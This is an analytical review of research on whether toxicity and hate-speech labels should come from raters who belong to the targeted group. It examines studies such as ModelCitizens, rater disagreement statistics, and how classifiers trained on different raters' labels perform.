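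The in-group figure also covers people who are not marginalised. The groups under attack included white people and men, so a white man judging an attack on white men counted as an in-group rater. The published rates combine answers like his with those of Black women judging attacks on Black women.

In-group raters were stricter overall in this study, but out-group raters were stricter about certain kinds of reply. In their written explanations, in-group raters more often objected when the chatbot alluded to a group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters more often objected when the user said something offensive and the chatbot didn't challenge it, but they were also more likely to accept a disclaimer as a reason to let a reply pass.

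Some disagreements had little to do with identity. Raters differed over whether a fictional story about discrimination "promotes" it, and over who was to blame when a user had tricked the chatbot into a hateful reply. Clearer rules would settle many of these cases.

The researchers also matched half of the testers to the group they were attacking, expecting members to know the common insults and stereotypes best. In-group testers made the chatbot break the intended rule in 26% of attempts and out-group testers in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If members do know more about abuse of their group, that knowledge didn't help them get the chatbot to produce it.

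### When outsiders are stricter

*ModelCitizens* provides the clearest evidence that in-group raters are not always stricter. Three in-group and three out-group raters labelled each of its 6,822 posts, and Suvarna and colleagues found that the two panels' verdicts differed for 27.5% of them. Two panels of three would often disagree even if both came from the same group, so that percentage alone doesn't show how much identity matters, and the direction of the disagreements is more informative.

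Overall, the out-group panel alone found a post toxic (amplified harm) more often than the in-group panel alone did (missed harm), so replacing out-group labels with in-group ones would reduce the number of posts labeled toxic. Both terms are accurate only if the in-group panel was right.

The pattern varied by group:

| Whom the post was about | Out-group raters compared with in-group raters |
|---|---|
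| Black people, LGBTQ people, women | Gave higher toxicity ratings |
| Jewish people | More often found harm where in-group raters found none |
| Asian people | Gave lower toxicity ratings and more often missed harm |
| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | Erred in both directions about equally often |

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans overestimate offence against some of these groups because they have become especially alert to it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the comments that control raters misjudged in Goyal and colleagues' study, where outsiders found a sympathetic mention of gay relatives toxic.

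The wording of the task probably contributed, because it asks straight raters, for example, to guess how harmful LGBTQ people would find the statement that lesbian is "a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior". Raters who aren't sure may choose a higher score because calling a harmless post offensive seems less bad than dismissing an insult to someone else.

Context changed the results too. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote short conversations, some hostile and some harmless, around the original statements. Of the 6,822 posts, 4,302 are statements with these conversations added, so the dataset contains only 2,520 different statements. With the conversations, in-group and out-group raters disagreed less often about posts on Asian and Black people and more often about posts on the other groups. Missed harm rose on average, but amplified harm remained more common.

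The in-group raters weren't typical of their groups, so generalising from the differences between groups is risky. Men made up 90% of the Jewish raters. Women were more lenient than outsiders about posts on women, but 93% of the women rating those posts were Christian, so the finding may not hold for secular women.

### Why the directions conflict

The studies conflict most on content about Black people. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters judged it more strictly than white raters did, while Suvarna and colleagues found that Black raters were more lenient than raters outside the group. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the African American pool gave almost the same toxicity labels as the control pool on average, but the comments they rated also covered other subjects.

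| Study | What raters read | What they judged | In-group raters compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | News comments | Toxicity and four related qualities | Nearly the same on average, with large gaps in both directions |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Social media comments | Ten questions about hatefulness | Somewhat stricter, including white raters |
| Giorgi and colleagues | The same social media comments | Whether a comment was hate speech | Stricter for 10 identities, more lenient for 6, unclear for 13 |
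| Weidinger and colleagues | Dialogues with a chatbot under attack | Whether the chatbot broke a rule | Stricter on hate speech, no clear difference on stereotypes |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Machine-written statements | Harm to the target group | Stricter about Asian people, more lenient about several other groups |

Part of the explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Raters can judge whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion without thinking about the target group, because that is partly a question about manners. But raters who aren't Black have to guess whether a post harms Black people. The chatbot study asked whether a reply broke a written rule, so raters who agreed that a reply was offensive could still disagree about whether the rule covered it.

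The mix of texts in a dataset probably matters at least as much. Outsiders can miss harm only if the dataset contains abuse they don't recognise, and can overstate it only if the dataset contains harmless text that looks hostile to them. Suppose outsiders miss 30% of coded insults and object to 30% of harmless posts that look hostile. In a dataset with 300 coded insults and 100 such harmless posts, they would miss 90 insults and wrongly object to 30 posts. Switching to in-group raters who make neither mistake would add 60 toxic labels overall. With 100 coded insults and 300 such harmless posts, the same switch would remove 60.

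In this example the raters behave identically in both datasets, yet in-group raters would appear stricter in one study and more lenient in the other. The average difference between in-group raters and outsiders therefore depends on the texts as much as on the people. *ModelCitizens* drew its statements from a collection balanced between toxic and harmless statements that mention minorities, so outsiders had many chances to object to something harmless. The corpus behind the two analyses of social media comments includes crude slurs and threats, which hardly anyone would mistake for friendly remarks, so the remaining disagreement is about how hateful they are.

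The direction of disagreement also depends on the group. In *ModelCitizens*, the question and the source of the text were the same for all eight groups, yet outsiders were too lenient about Asian people and too strict about Black people by the in-group's standard. A plausible explanation is that stereotypes of Asian people often sound like compliments, so outsiders may overlook them, while many Americans have learned to be careful about any generalisation about Black people. This is not established, because the statements about the two groups also differed.

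Finally, the studies used different comparison groups. Goyal and colleagues compared LGBTQ raters with people who were neither LGBTQ nor African American. Giorgi and colleagues compared each group with everyone else, including members of other minorities. If people who face one kind of prejudice are also alert to other kinds, Giorgi and colleagues' comparison will make in-group raters look less distinctive.

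### More than a change in strictness

If in-group raters were simply stricter or more lenient than others, a company wouldn't need to match raters to content. It could keep its random pool and change how many raters must object before a comment counts as toxic, for example from three of five to two if in-group raters were stricter, or to four if they were more lenient.

Goyal and colleagues' examples show why changing the number of objections needed to flag a comment wouldn't reproduce in-group raters' labels. None of the five control raters objected to the comment about the black killer and white victims, so even a threshold of one objection would miss it. Four of the five objected to the comment about fearing for gay relatives, so a lower threshold would still wrongly flag it and would add many new mistakes. A threshold high enough to clear that comment would miss more coded insults. Where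 in-group raters differ from others in both directions, reproducing their labels requires judging individual comments differently.

A team could also easily underestimate the effect of matching if it measured only the share of comments labelled toxic. That share might barely change, leading the team to conclude that identity made no difference, even if hundreds of comments had switched from toxic to harmless and hundreds more had switched the other way. Comparing the labels comment by comment would reveal these changes, and a second panel from the same group would show how many labels would have changed anyway.

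Sachdeva and colleagues found Black raters more sensitive to abuse of Black people, but they would rather train majority raters to reach the same sensitivity than bring in minority raters to label abuse of their own group. They consider training more sustainable, and it would also spare minority raters a good deal of unpleasant work. But this approach assumes that outsiders need to become stricter. In *ModelCitizens*, the outsiders who rated posts about Black people were already stricter than the Black raters, so training them to look harder for offence would have moved their labels further from the Black raters' labels.

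## Is it identity, or experience, attitudes and individual difference?

When in-group and out-group raters label a post differently, their identities are only one possible reason. They may also differ in their politics or experiences, and any two people will disagree about some posts. To find out how much identity contributes, researchers first need to know how often members of the same group disagree.

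### Two panels from one group

Suppose three women label a post about women, and each has a 70% chance of calling it toxic. The majority will call it toxic 78% of the time:

(0.7)<sup>3</sup> + 3(0.7)<sup>2</sup>(0.3) = 0.784

A second panel of three women has the same 78% chance, so the two panels will reach different verdicts 34% of the time (2 × 0.784 × 0.216) by chance alone.

| Chance that each rater calls the post toxic | Two panels of 3 differ | Two panels of 25 differ |
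|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 26% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 80% | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 5% | Almost never |

In *ModelCitizens*, the in-group and out-group panels differed on 27.5% of posts. Two panels from the same group would differ almost as often (26%) if every rater had a 75% chance of calling each post toxic. However, out-group raters were stricter about some groups and more lenient about others, which random variation can't explain.

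A real difference between groups would only slightly change how often their panels disagree. If in-group raters have an 80% chance of calling a post toxic and out-group raters have a 60% chance, their panels will differ 38% of the time. If everyone had a 70% chance, two panels would still differ 34% of the time. Suvarna and colleagues had no second in-group panel, so nobody knows how many of their disputed labels would also have changed with one.

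### Separating groups from chance

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, offer a way to estimate the role of chance in existing datasets. They look at polarisation, where raters form separate camps instead of scattering around one answer.

Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5. Five choose 1, one chooses 2, nobody chooses 3, one chooses 4 and three choose 5. The counts fall to zero as you move away from the most popular answer, then rise again. The largest rise between neighbouring ratings is two, from one person to three. Dividing that rise by the five people who chose the most popular answer gives a polarisation of 0.4. A comment whose ratings have a single peak scores 0, and one with two equally popular answers far apart can score 1.

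The researchers then compute the same figure for one group of raters, such as the women who rated the comment, and for random sets of raters of the same size. If gender is unrelated to the camps, the women should be about as polarised as a random set. The final score averages this comparison over many comments and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the group is as polarised as a random set.

By this test, ethnicity was significantly linked to polarisation in three of four datasets, and gender in two. Two of the datasets contain chatbot conversations, each rated by dozens of people. The other two contain comments, each rated by five or six people.

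Most of the links were weak. Of the eleven significant scores for ethnicity and for men and women, nine were within 0.15 of zero. The score furthest from zero, 0.53, was for transgender raters, but it came from only 31 cases. Significance is also fairly easy to reach, because the test compares the real score with the average of the random ones, and running more random splits can make a tiny difference significant.

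In the datasets with few raters per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found some comments on which raters stayed polarised however they were grouped. This could mean that the disagreement was purely individual, or that five people were too few to reveal the groups behind it. The researchers recommend about 20 raters per comment, whereas *ModelCitizens* had six. Beyond about 20, extra raters improve the estimates very little.

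### Strict people and strict groups

A group can look strict because it happens to include a few very strict people. This matters a good deal for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), one of the main works cited in favour of a demographic effect. Pei and Jurgens collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, a sample representative of the US population in sex, age and race, and concluded that raters' backgrounds play a significant role in their judgements. In one part of their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people each rated how offensive about 50 Reddit comments were.

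In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis of that part with one change. They gave every rater a personal baseline for strictness, much like the severity score in Sachdeva and colleagues' model. All the significant demographic differences disappeared.

The sample was too small to show whether the groups label differently. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group in the first analysis and 0.19 points higher in the second, on a five-point scale. But the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, because the first analysis treated 50 ratings from one strict woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about her group, while the second counted her as one person. After this correction, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.50.

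The higher agreement within demographic groups that *P1SCO* reports is also weaker support for a group effect than it first seems. On most labels, women agreed with each other more than the whole pool did, but men mostly agreed with each other less. The platform a comment came from predicted its labels better than anything about the raters did.

### How much of the variation is demographic?

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, quantified the influence of demographics on raters' labels. They analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not sexist by six people. Their model gave every tweet and every rater a baseline and estimated the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

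The paper reports that demographics account for about 8% of the variation in labels and attributes the other 92% mainly to the tweets. Its results don't support this division. The 92% combines differences between tweets, between individual raters and between the two languages. With the usual allowance for randomness in this kind of model, tweets account for about 79% of the variation, individual raters for 13% and language for less than 1%. The remaining 8% is that randomness, not the estimated effects of demographics, which the calculation leaves out.

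The 13% for individuals is substantial. A rater who is one standard deviation stricter than another with the same demographic profile has about ten times the odds of calling a given tweet sexist.

Some demographic effects were large too. With the other characteristics in the model equal, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, but raters living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of raters living in Europe. Combining the two effects, the predicted odds for a Black rater in Africa are about 0.3 times those for a White rater in Europe. A company that relied on the 5.5 figure and hired Black raters in Nairobi to detect more sexism would probably have fewer tweets labelled sexist than if it had hired White Europeans.

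The gender result is the most relevant to matching. The tweets were about sexism, so women were the obvious in-group, yet women's and men's estimated odds were almost the same and did not differ significantly.

Hu and Collier's 2024 analysis of several language datasets also found that demographics explain little, with raters' characteristics consistently accounting for less than 10% of the variation in labels. But share of variance is a misleading measure for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 4.5% of the raters, and its members score posts one standard deviation higher on average than everyone else. That would be a very large difference by the standards of this research, yet group membership would explain only about 4% of the variation because so few raters belong to the group. If the same group made up half of the pool, the figure would be 20%. A low share of variance therefore can't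 show that a small minority reads posts the way everyone else does.

### Knowing the person or knowing the group

Researchers can also measure how informative a rater's identity is by testing whether it helps predict their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues earlier found that adding demographic groups did not improve a model already trained on each rater's own labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also tested the model's predictions for raters absent from its training data.

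The researchers used about 148,000 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, including rating how offensive comments were and how polite emails were. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number.

When the model predicted how raters in its training data would label new texts, demographics helped somewhat and the rater's identification number helped much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. When the raters were new, adding demographics barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

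The researchers explain the contrast by looking at whose predictions had improved. Demographics helped most for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her rating habits. Demographics brought little or no improvement for people who shared a profile with many others, so the model had apparently learned about individuals and almost nothing about groups.

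A team that recruits by identity is in the same position as the model with new raters, since it knows a person's group but has never seen her label anything. The result is fairly discouraging for such a team, but the test wasn't designed around matching. Most of the texts had nothing to do with the raters' own groups, and the profiles left out religion and sexuality. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that demographics may matter little for texts in general but still matter for carefully chosen ones.

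The evidence is also mixed. Fleisig and colleagues, who built the system for predicting a target group's scores, found that using raters' demographics improved its predictions, while using their identification numbers made the predictions worse. Nobody has explained why this result conflicts with the other findings.

### Attitudes and the company they keep

If identity explains so little, attitudes are an obvious alternative, and two older studies pointed towards them. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem compared amateur raters with activists, who differed from them in commitment and knowledge. Activism isn't a demographic category. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined raters' politics. As Maurer and colleagues summarise the results, more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity scores than other raters did, but gave posts in African American English higher ones. A general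 tendency to rate strictly or leniently couldn't explain both differences.

Maurer and colleagues studied raters and texts together, using four datasets of offensive or hateful language with up to 19 facts about each rater and more than 300 measurable features of each text, such as its number of slurs. With so many possible effects, some would look important by chance, so the researchers used a statistical method that pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero and reported only the effects that remained.

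In POPQUORN and in the hate speech corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues had studied, rater characteristics survived only in combination with other variables. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the hate speech corpus, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones if they were conservative, and higher scores if they were liberal.

This doesn't refute Sachdeva and colleagues' finding that Black raters were more sensitive to comments about Black people. The text features were counts of different kinds of words and didn't include which group a comment was about, so the analysis couldn't directly detect an in-group effect.

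The third dataset came from more than 4,000 raters in several countries. Maurer and colleagues split the raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. In both halves, people who cared strongly about protecting the vulnerable labelled differently from others. Some evidence also suggested that women gave higher scores to comments containing slurs about prostitution. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, although both had labelled the same texts under the same guidelines.

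In the fourth dataset, two attitudes predicted toxicity scores in every sample the researchers drew: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed. These results are less informative than they look because the removal question nearly repeats the toxicity question, since someone who wants a comment removed has usually found it toxic. A team also can't recruit people by their reaction to a comment they haven't read yet.

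General attitudes don't have that problem, since a team can ask about them in advance. But attitudes and experience may be how identity affects labels. In the earlier example, 40% of the group have suffered serious harassment, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose that people who have been harassed call a certain post toxic 70% of the time and people who haven't do so 50% of the time, whatever their group. The group as a whole would then call it toxic 58% of the time and everyone else 54%. A model that included harassment would show no effect of identity, even though the group does label differently and more of its members have been harassed because of who they are.

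Harassment still makes a difference of 20 points here, while group membership makes a difference of only four, which supports the critics' advice to ask about experience. Selecting raters by their opinions is harder to defend. A team that recruits only people who consider online toxicity a serious problem has partly chosen its labels in advance, and so has a team that excludes conservatives. Defenders of matching can fairly reply that recruiting Muslims doesn't determine how they will label the content.

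### Disagreement inside a community

Reclaimed slurs should be a strong case for using in-group raters, because outsiders often can't tell whether a slur is meant affectionately or abusively. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much members of a community agree about these slurs. Chance had also worked on *ModelCitizens*, which recommended in-group labels as the gold standard.

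The researchers recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each person labelled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, or the b-word for women. They said whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first supposing that the post's author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

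The next table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is outside the group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

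These figures are very low, and one is below chance. All the raters for a slur agreed on whether it was being reclaimed in only 3% to 7% of posts, and their unanimous answer was nearly always that it was not. The raters came from similar professional circles, so a more typical sample of each community might well have agreed even less.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One post joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment", which one rater took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. Some posts used the f-slur to mean cigarettes, as British people do. The raters also had no training, and they couldn't see who wrote each post or the conversation around it.

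Interviews with seven of the raters suggest that much of the rest reflected real differences between them. A trans interviewee saw the f-word as another group's word, because the people who had reclaimed it were mainly gay men who aren't trans. Others had grown up outside the United States, with different slurs and different rules about who could use them. One rater who grew up in Nigeria remembered hearing anti-gay slurs more often than the n-word. A platform's screening question would group all these people with Americans who had heard the words all their lives.

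The study had no out-group panel, so it can't show whether outsiders would have agreed with each other more or less, or whose labels would have been better. Three outsiders might be just as divided and also miss the references. But the results do give reason to doubt that any three in-group raters' verdict on a reclaimed slur represents the community's view. Raters were also less willing to report a post containing the n-word or the f-word if they thought its author belonged to the group, so a team might learn more from knowing who wrote a post than from changing who rates it.

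### Bringing experience to mind

Critics' preferred alternative to identity is experience, and one recent study comes close to testing both. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States to rate the harmfulness of 30 short posts about immigration, religion or gender. The posts contained no slurs and looked like ordinary opinion. The researchers wrote them so that someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly understand them differently, so matching had an unusually good chance of making a difference.

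Half of the raters had relevant experience, according to Prolific's screening questions. For the posts on religion, for example, this half belonged to minority faiths, while the other half were Christian or not religious. Raters with relevant experience felt that the posts had more to do with them (3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for the others), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

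This is a problem for critics of matching as well as for its supporters. All 52 raters selected by the screening questions said, when asked directly, that they had personal experience of the topic, while only seven of the others did. Selecting raters by self-reported experience would therefore have produced nearly the same two groups and probably the same result. With 52 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

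The researchers also tested whether experience matters more when raters have just been thinking about it. Before labelling, 60 of the 104 raters read a short story about a dispute related to the posts they would label and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked them up to five questions about their own lives. The software turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

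Raters who had the interview gave higher harm ratings on average, 3.12 compared with 2.78 on the five-point scale (p = 0.029). They also agreed with one another less (alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11). In a subsample of 24 raters, 51% of the interview group's written explanations drew on the rater's own position or on recognising a familiar kind of talk, compared with 21% in the other group. Explanations that relied only on the literal wording made up 13% of the interview group's total and 41% of the other group's.

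The interview affected people without the screened experience at least as much as those with it, often because they had other experience to draw on. Some men rating posts about gender wrote about class and where they grew up. Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's background works more like a state that the task can switch on than a fixed attribute.

The interview may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. They reply that a hint would have moved everyone the same way and raised agreement, whereas agreement fell. That reply is less convincing for the posts about religion, where the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread of answers stayed about the same, as it would if there had been a hint. The chatbot could also have shaped the accounts it wrote for people. And with agreement this close to chance, it is hard to tell a richer mixture of views from more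 random answers, although raters in the interview group didn't rush or write shorter explanations.

### Small averages and large effects on a few posts

An average can hide an effect, as it did for the posts about gender in the same study. After the interview, raters felt much more strongly that these posts concerned them, and their answers spread out more than on any other topic. Yet the average harm rating only fell from 2.94 to 2.88, because some raters moved up the scale and others moved down.

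Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use simulated data to show the same problem for groups. In their example, men call one comment toxic and women call another toxic. Gender completely explains the disagreement on each comment. But if a researcher combines the two comments, men and women have both given a mixture of high and low scores, and gender seems irrelevant. Their method therefore compares raters within each comment before averaging.

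An invented dataset of 1,000 posts shows how far this can go.

| Kind of post | Number | In-group raters who find it toxic | Others who find it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that both groups read alike | 900 | Same as others | Same as in-group |
| Coded insults | 60 | 80% | 30% |
| Harmless posts that look hostile | 40 | 30% | 80% |

Across the whole dataset, in-group raters find posts toxic just one percentage point more often than others do. If the groups are equally large and about half of all labels are "toxic", that average gap explains about 0.01% of the variation. Even if the gap is allowed to differ for every post, identity explains only 2.5% of the variation. Yet switching to in-group raters would usually reverse the majority verdict on 100 posts, or one in ten. Identity can therefore explain little of the variation in the whole dataset and still matter a lot to a user who keeps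 seeing the 60 coded insults.

Effects can also be concentrated in a few posts without cancelling each other out. The next table applies Mohammadi and colleagues' odds ratio of 5.5 for Black raters to tweets that differ in how obviously sexist they are.

| Chance that a White rater calls the tweet sexist | Chance for a Black rater with otherwise the same profile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% |
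| 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

The odds ratio is the same in every row, but it produces a much larger percentage-point gap for debatable tweets than for obvious ones. Most tweets in that collection were fairly clear to most raters, and the average gap across all of them is roughly ten percentage points.

The weak average effects of demographics are therefore good evidence against matching raters to every item, but not against matching them to a few kinds of item. Maurer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They suggest, for example, having many women from different backgrounds label posts that contain slurs against women, while accepting a less specific group of raters for uncontroversial posts.

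A team would have to recruit by identity even to find out which kinds of post divide the groups. If it followed Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's advice to use 20 raters per post and wanted half of them in-group, it would need ten members of the group for each post. For a group that makes up 4.5% of the pool, getting ten by random selection would take about 220 raters per post.

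## Do matched labels make a classifier better, and fairer to whom?

Companies pay for labels mainly to train classifiers, so matching helps users only if it changes what a classifier does. Two of the studies that compared in-group and out-group labels tested this by training the same kind of model on labels from different groups of raters. Neither provides good evidence that matching makes a classifier more accurate overall, though one found a promising effect on harmless comments that mention gay people.

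### A gap of two posts

Suvarna and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on 6,153 posts from their dataset. They trained one version on out-group labels, one on in-group labels, and one on pooled labels (a majority vote of both groups). They then tested the models on the remaining 669 posts, treating the in-group labels as the correct answers.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 669 |
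|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| Pooled | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

The researchers conclude that in-group labels may carry more reliable signals, which pooling dilutes, but the in-group version beat the pooled version by only two of 669 posts, or about 0.3 points. Sampling error alone gives each score a margin of about 3.3 points either way. Retraining the same model with a different random starting point could also easily shift its score by two posts.

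The 19-post gap between the in-group and out-group versions is more interesting, though still uncertain. All the versions were tested on the same posts, so the gap between any two comes only from the posts they classified differently. If there were 101 such posts, the in-group version would have been right on 60 and the out-group version on 41. A fair coin tossed 101 times gives a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

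Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of post, regardless of who labeled it. Out-group labels raised accuracy by 8.0 points, pooled labels by 10.6 and in-group labels by 10.9. The study's more prominent result, that its in-group classifier beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5 points, isn't evidence for matching, because the pooled classifier beat it by 5.2.

The results for single groups are even less certain. The published percentages imply that the test contained only 66 posts about LGBTQ people and 107 about women, so the margins of error are roughly 11 and 7 points. The in-group version was most accurate on posts about women (85.0%) and least accurate on posts about Latino people (67.6%) and Jewish people (67.9%).

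### Three classifiers on three tests

Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, an older language model, on the same comments. One learned from the control pool's labels, one from the LGBTQ pool's and one from the African American pool's. Each comment's label was the share of raters in that pool who had called it toxic.

The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test comments came from three collections: artificial sentences built to reveal bias; HateCheck, a set of short test cases aimed at known weaknesses of hate speech detectors; and Civil Comments, the collection of news comments that also supplied the training data.

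| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

On HateCheck, the classifier trained on labels from LGBTQ raters ranked 46 more pairs per thousand correctly than the control classifier did, but on Civil Comments it ranked 34 fewer correctly. The classifier trained on labels from African American raters ranked 37 fewer pairs per thousand correctly than the control on HateCheck and 11 more on Civil Comments. If matching simply improved labels, both classifiers should have beaten the control on both tests.

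Goyal and colleagues emphasise that classifiers trained on labels from specialised pools can beat Perspective with far less training data. This happened only on HateCheck, where the control classifier also beat Perspective, so the specialised pools can't fully explain the advantage. The table gives one score per classifier with no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

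### Harmless comments that mention a group

*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that popular hate detectors scored text as more hateful merely for mentioning certain identities. It also warns that detectors may flag posts that express anger at hate.

Goyal and colleagues measured this problem with a version of AUC that compares harmless sentences containing a term such as "gay" with toxic sentences that don't. A low score means that the classifier often ranks a harmless mention of gay people as more toxic than actual abuse that doesn't mention them.

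The control classifier did less well on this measure for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Training on LGBTQ labels improved the scores for all four, though only slightly for "gay". This is the most encouraging result for matching in either study, because it concerns an error that harms the group directly. Training on African American labels improved the score for "muslim" but worsened those for "gay" and "queer". A team that hired raters from one minority to label content about all minorities could therefore make the classifier worse for some of them.

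The improvement for "muslim" is hard to attribute to insider knowledge, since neither pool was recruited for being Muslim. People who face one kind of prejudice may judge other kinds more carefully, or the control pool's labels may have been unusually poor for this term.

Individual comments also show that the LGBTQ labels didn't remove every error of this kind. One commenter supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The control classifier scored that comment 0.52 for toxicity, and the LGBTQ-trained one scored it 0.12. Another commenter defended gay people by asking how they could be failing to love God by doing what is natural for them. The control classifier scored that comment 0.39, but the LGBTQ-trained one scored it 0.73.

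### When one group supplies both the lessons and the exam

In *ModelCitizens*, in-group raters supplied both the training labels for one version of the classifier and the correct answers used to test every version. This design favours the version trained on in-group labels, and a larger test set wouldn't solve the problem.

The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts in the full dataset. If the test posts were similar and the in-group panel's answers were the standard, a classifier that copied that panel perfectly would score 100%, and one that copied the out-group panel perfectly would score about 72.5%. The scores would swap if the out-group panel's answers were the standard, so neither result would show which panel was right.

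Given that built-in advantage, a lead of 2.9 points over the out-group version is surprisingly small. Much of the disagreement between the panels may have been random, which no classifier can learn. Or 6,153 posts may have been too few for the model to learn what in-group raters see.

Testing on outside datasets can reduce this circularity. Suvarna and colleagues also tested their in-group classifier on three such datasets, including one based on Facebook's moderation policies, and it beat the original Llama model on all three, by 1.7 to 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. But they published no such scores for the out-group and pooled versions, so we can't tell from these tests whether the choice of raters made any difference.

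In-group labels are also used to test classifiers on tasks other than toxicity. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of how software detects emotion in African American English, uses the in-group majority's answer as its standard. It calls these answers "silver" labels, a useful reminder that they are approximate.

*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) reports an older experiment with a fuller comparison. The researchers trained classifiers to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using 20 per group to reduce the role of chance, and tested every classifier on both groups' labels. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms.

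| Whose labels were the standard | Classifier trained on the same group's labels | Classifier trained on the other group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.768 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| High school education or less | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.861 |

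Classifiers trained and tested on the same group's labels did better in only five of the eight rows. Native speakers' labels produced the better classifier even when it was tested against non-native speakers' labels. Using the same group for training and testing therefore helps, but another group's labels can still produce a better classifier if they are easier to learn from. The comments didn't target these groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about matching itself. But if Muslims' labels on comments about Muslims produced the better classifier even when tested against non-Muslims' labels, that would be much stronger evidence than *ModelCitizens* provides.

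*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a team that grouped raters by how they labelled rather than by who they were. Classifiers trained on labels from groups with low agreement did badly on test sets labelled by other groups.

### A small test with a mixed standard

*Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) came closer to a fair comparison, though on a tiny scale. Three volunteers of Muslim migrant background and three Western researchers labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit. The team trained one classifier on each group's labels and a third on everyone's, then tested all three on the same 168 tweets, whose labels were apparently based on both groups' answers.

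The published scores for hate speech imply the following counts.

| Labels used for training | Hateful tweets found, out of 18 | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Western researchers | 1 | 3 |
| Both groups | 11 | 19 |
| Muslim migrants | 17 | 25 |

This effect is far larger than the one in *ModelCitizens*. The classifier trained on the migrants' labels found nearly all the harmful tweets but raised more false alarms. Yet the researchers' classifier was the most accurate of the three (88%, against 85% for the other two), because most tweets were harmless and it flagged almost nothing. A program that called every tweet harmless would have been 89% accurate.

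The experiment had three raters in each group and 18 hateful tweets, so it can't show how Muslim and non-Muslim raters differ in general. The Western researchers may also have labelled too few tweets as hateful for their classifier to learn the pattern. In that case, a lower threshold for flagging might have helped about as much as different raters.

### What an independent test would look like

An independent test would evaluate classifiers against something other than the labels used to train them. A platform could train one classifier on in-group labels and another on pooled labels, then run both on new posts. Where the two disagreed, it would follow one at random and compare the outcomes.

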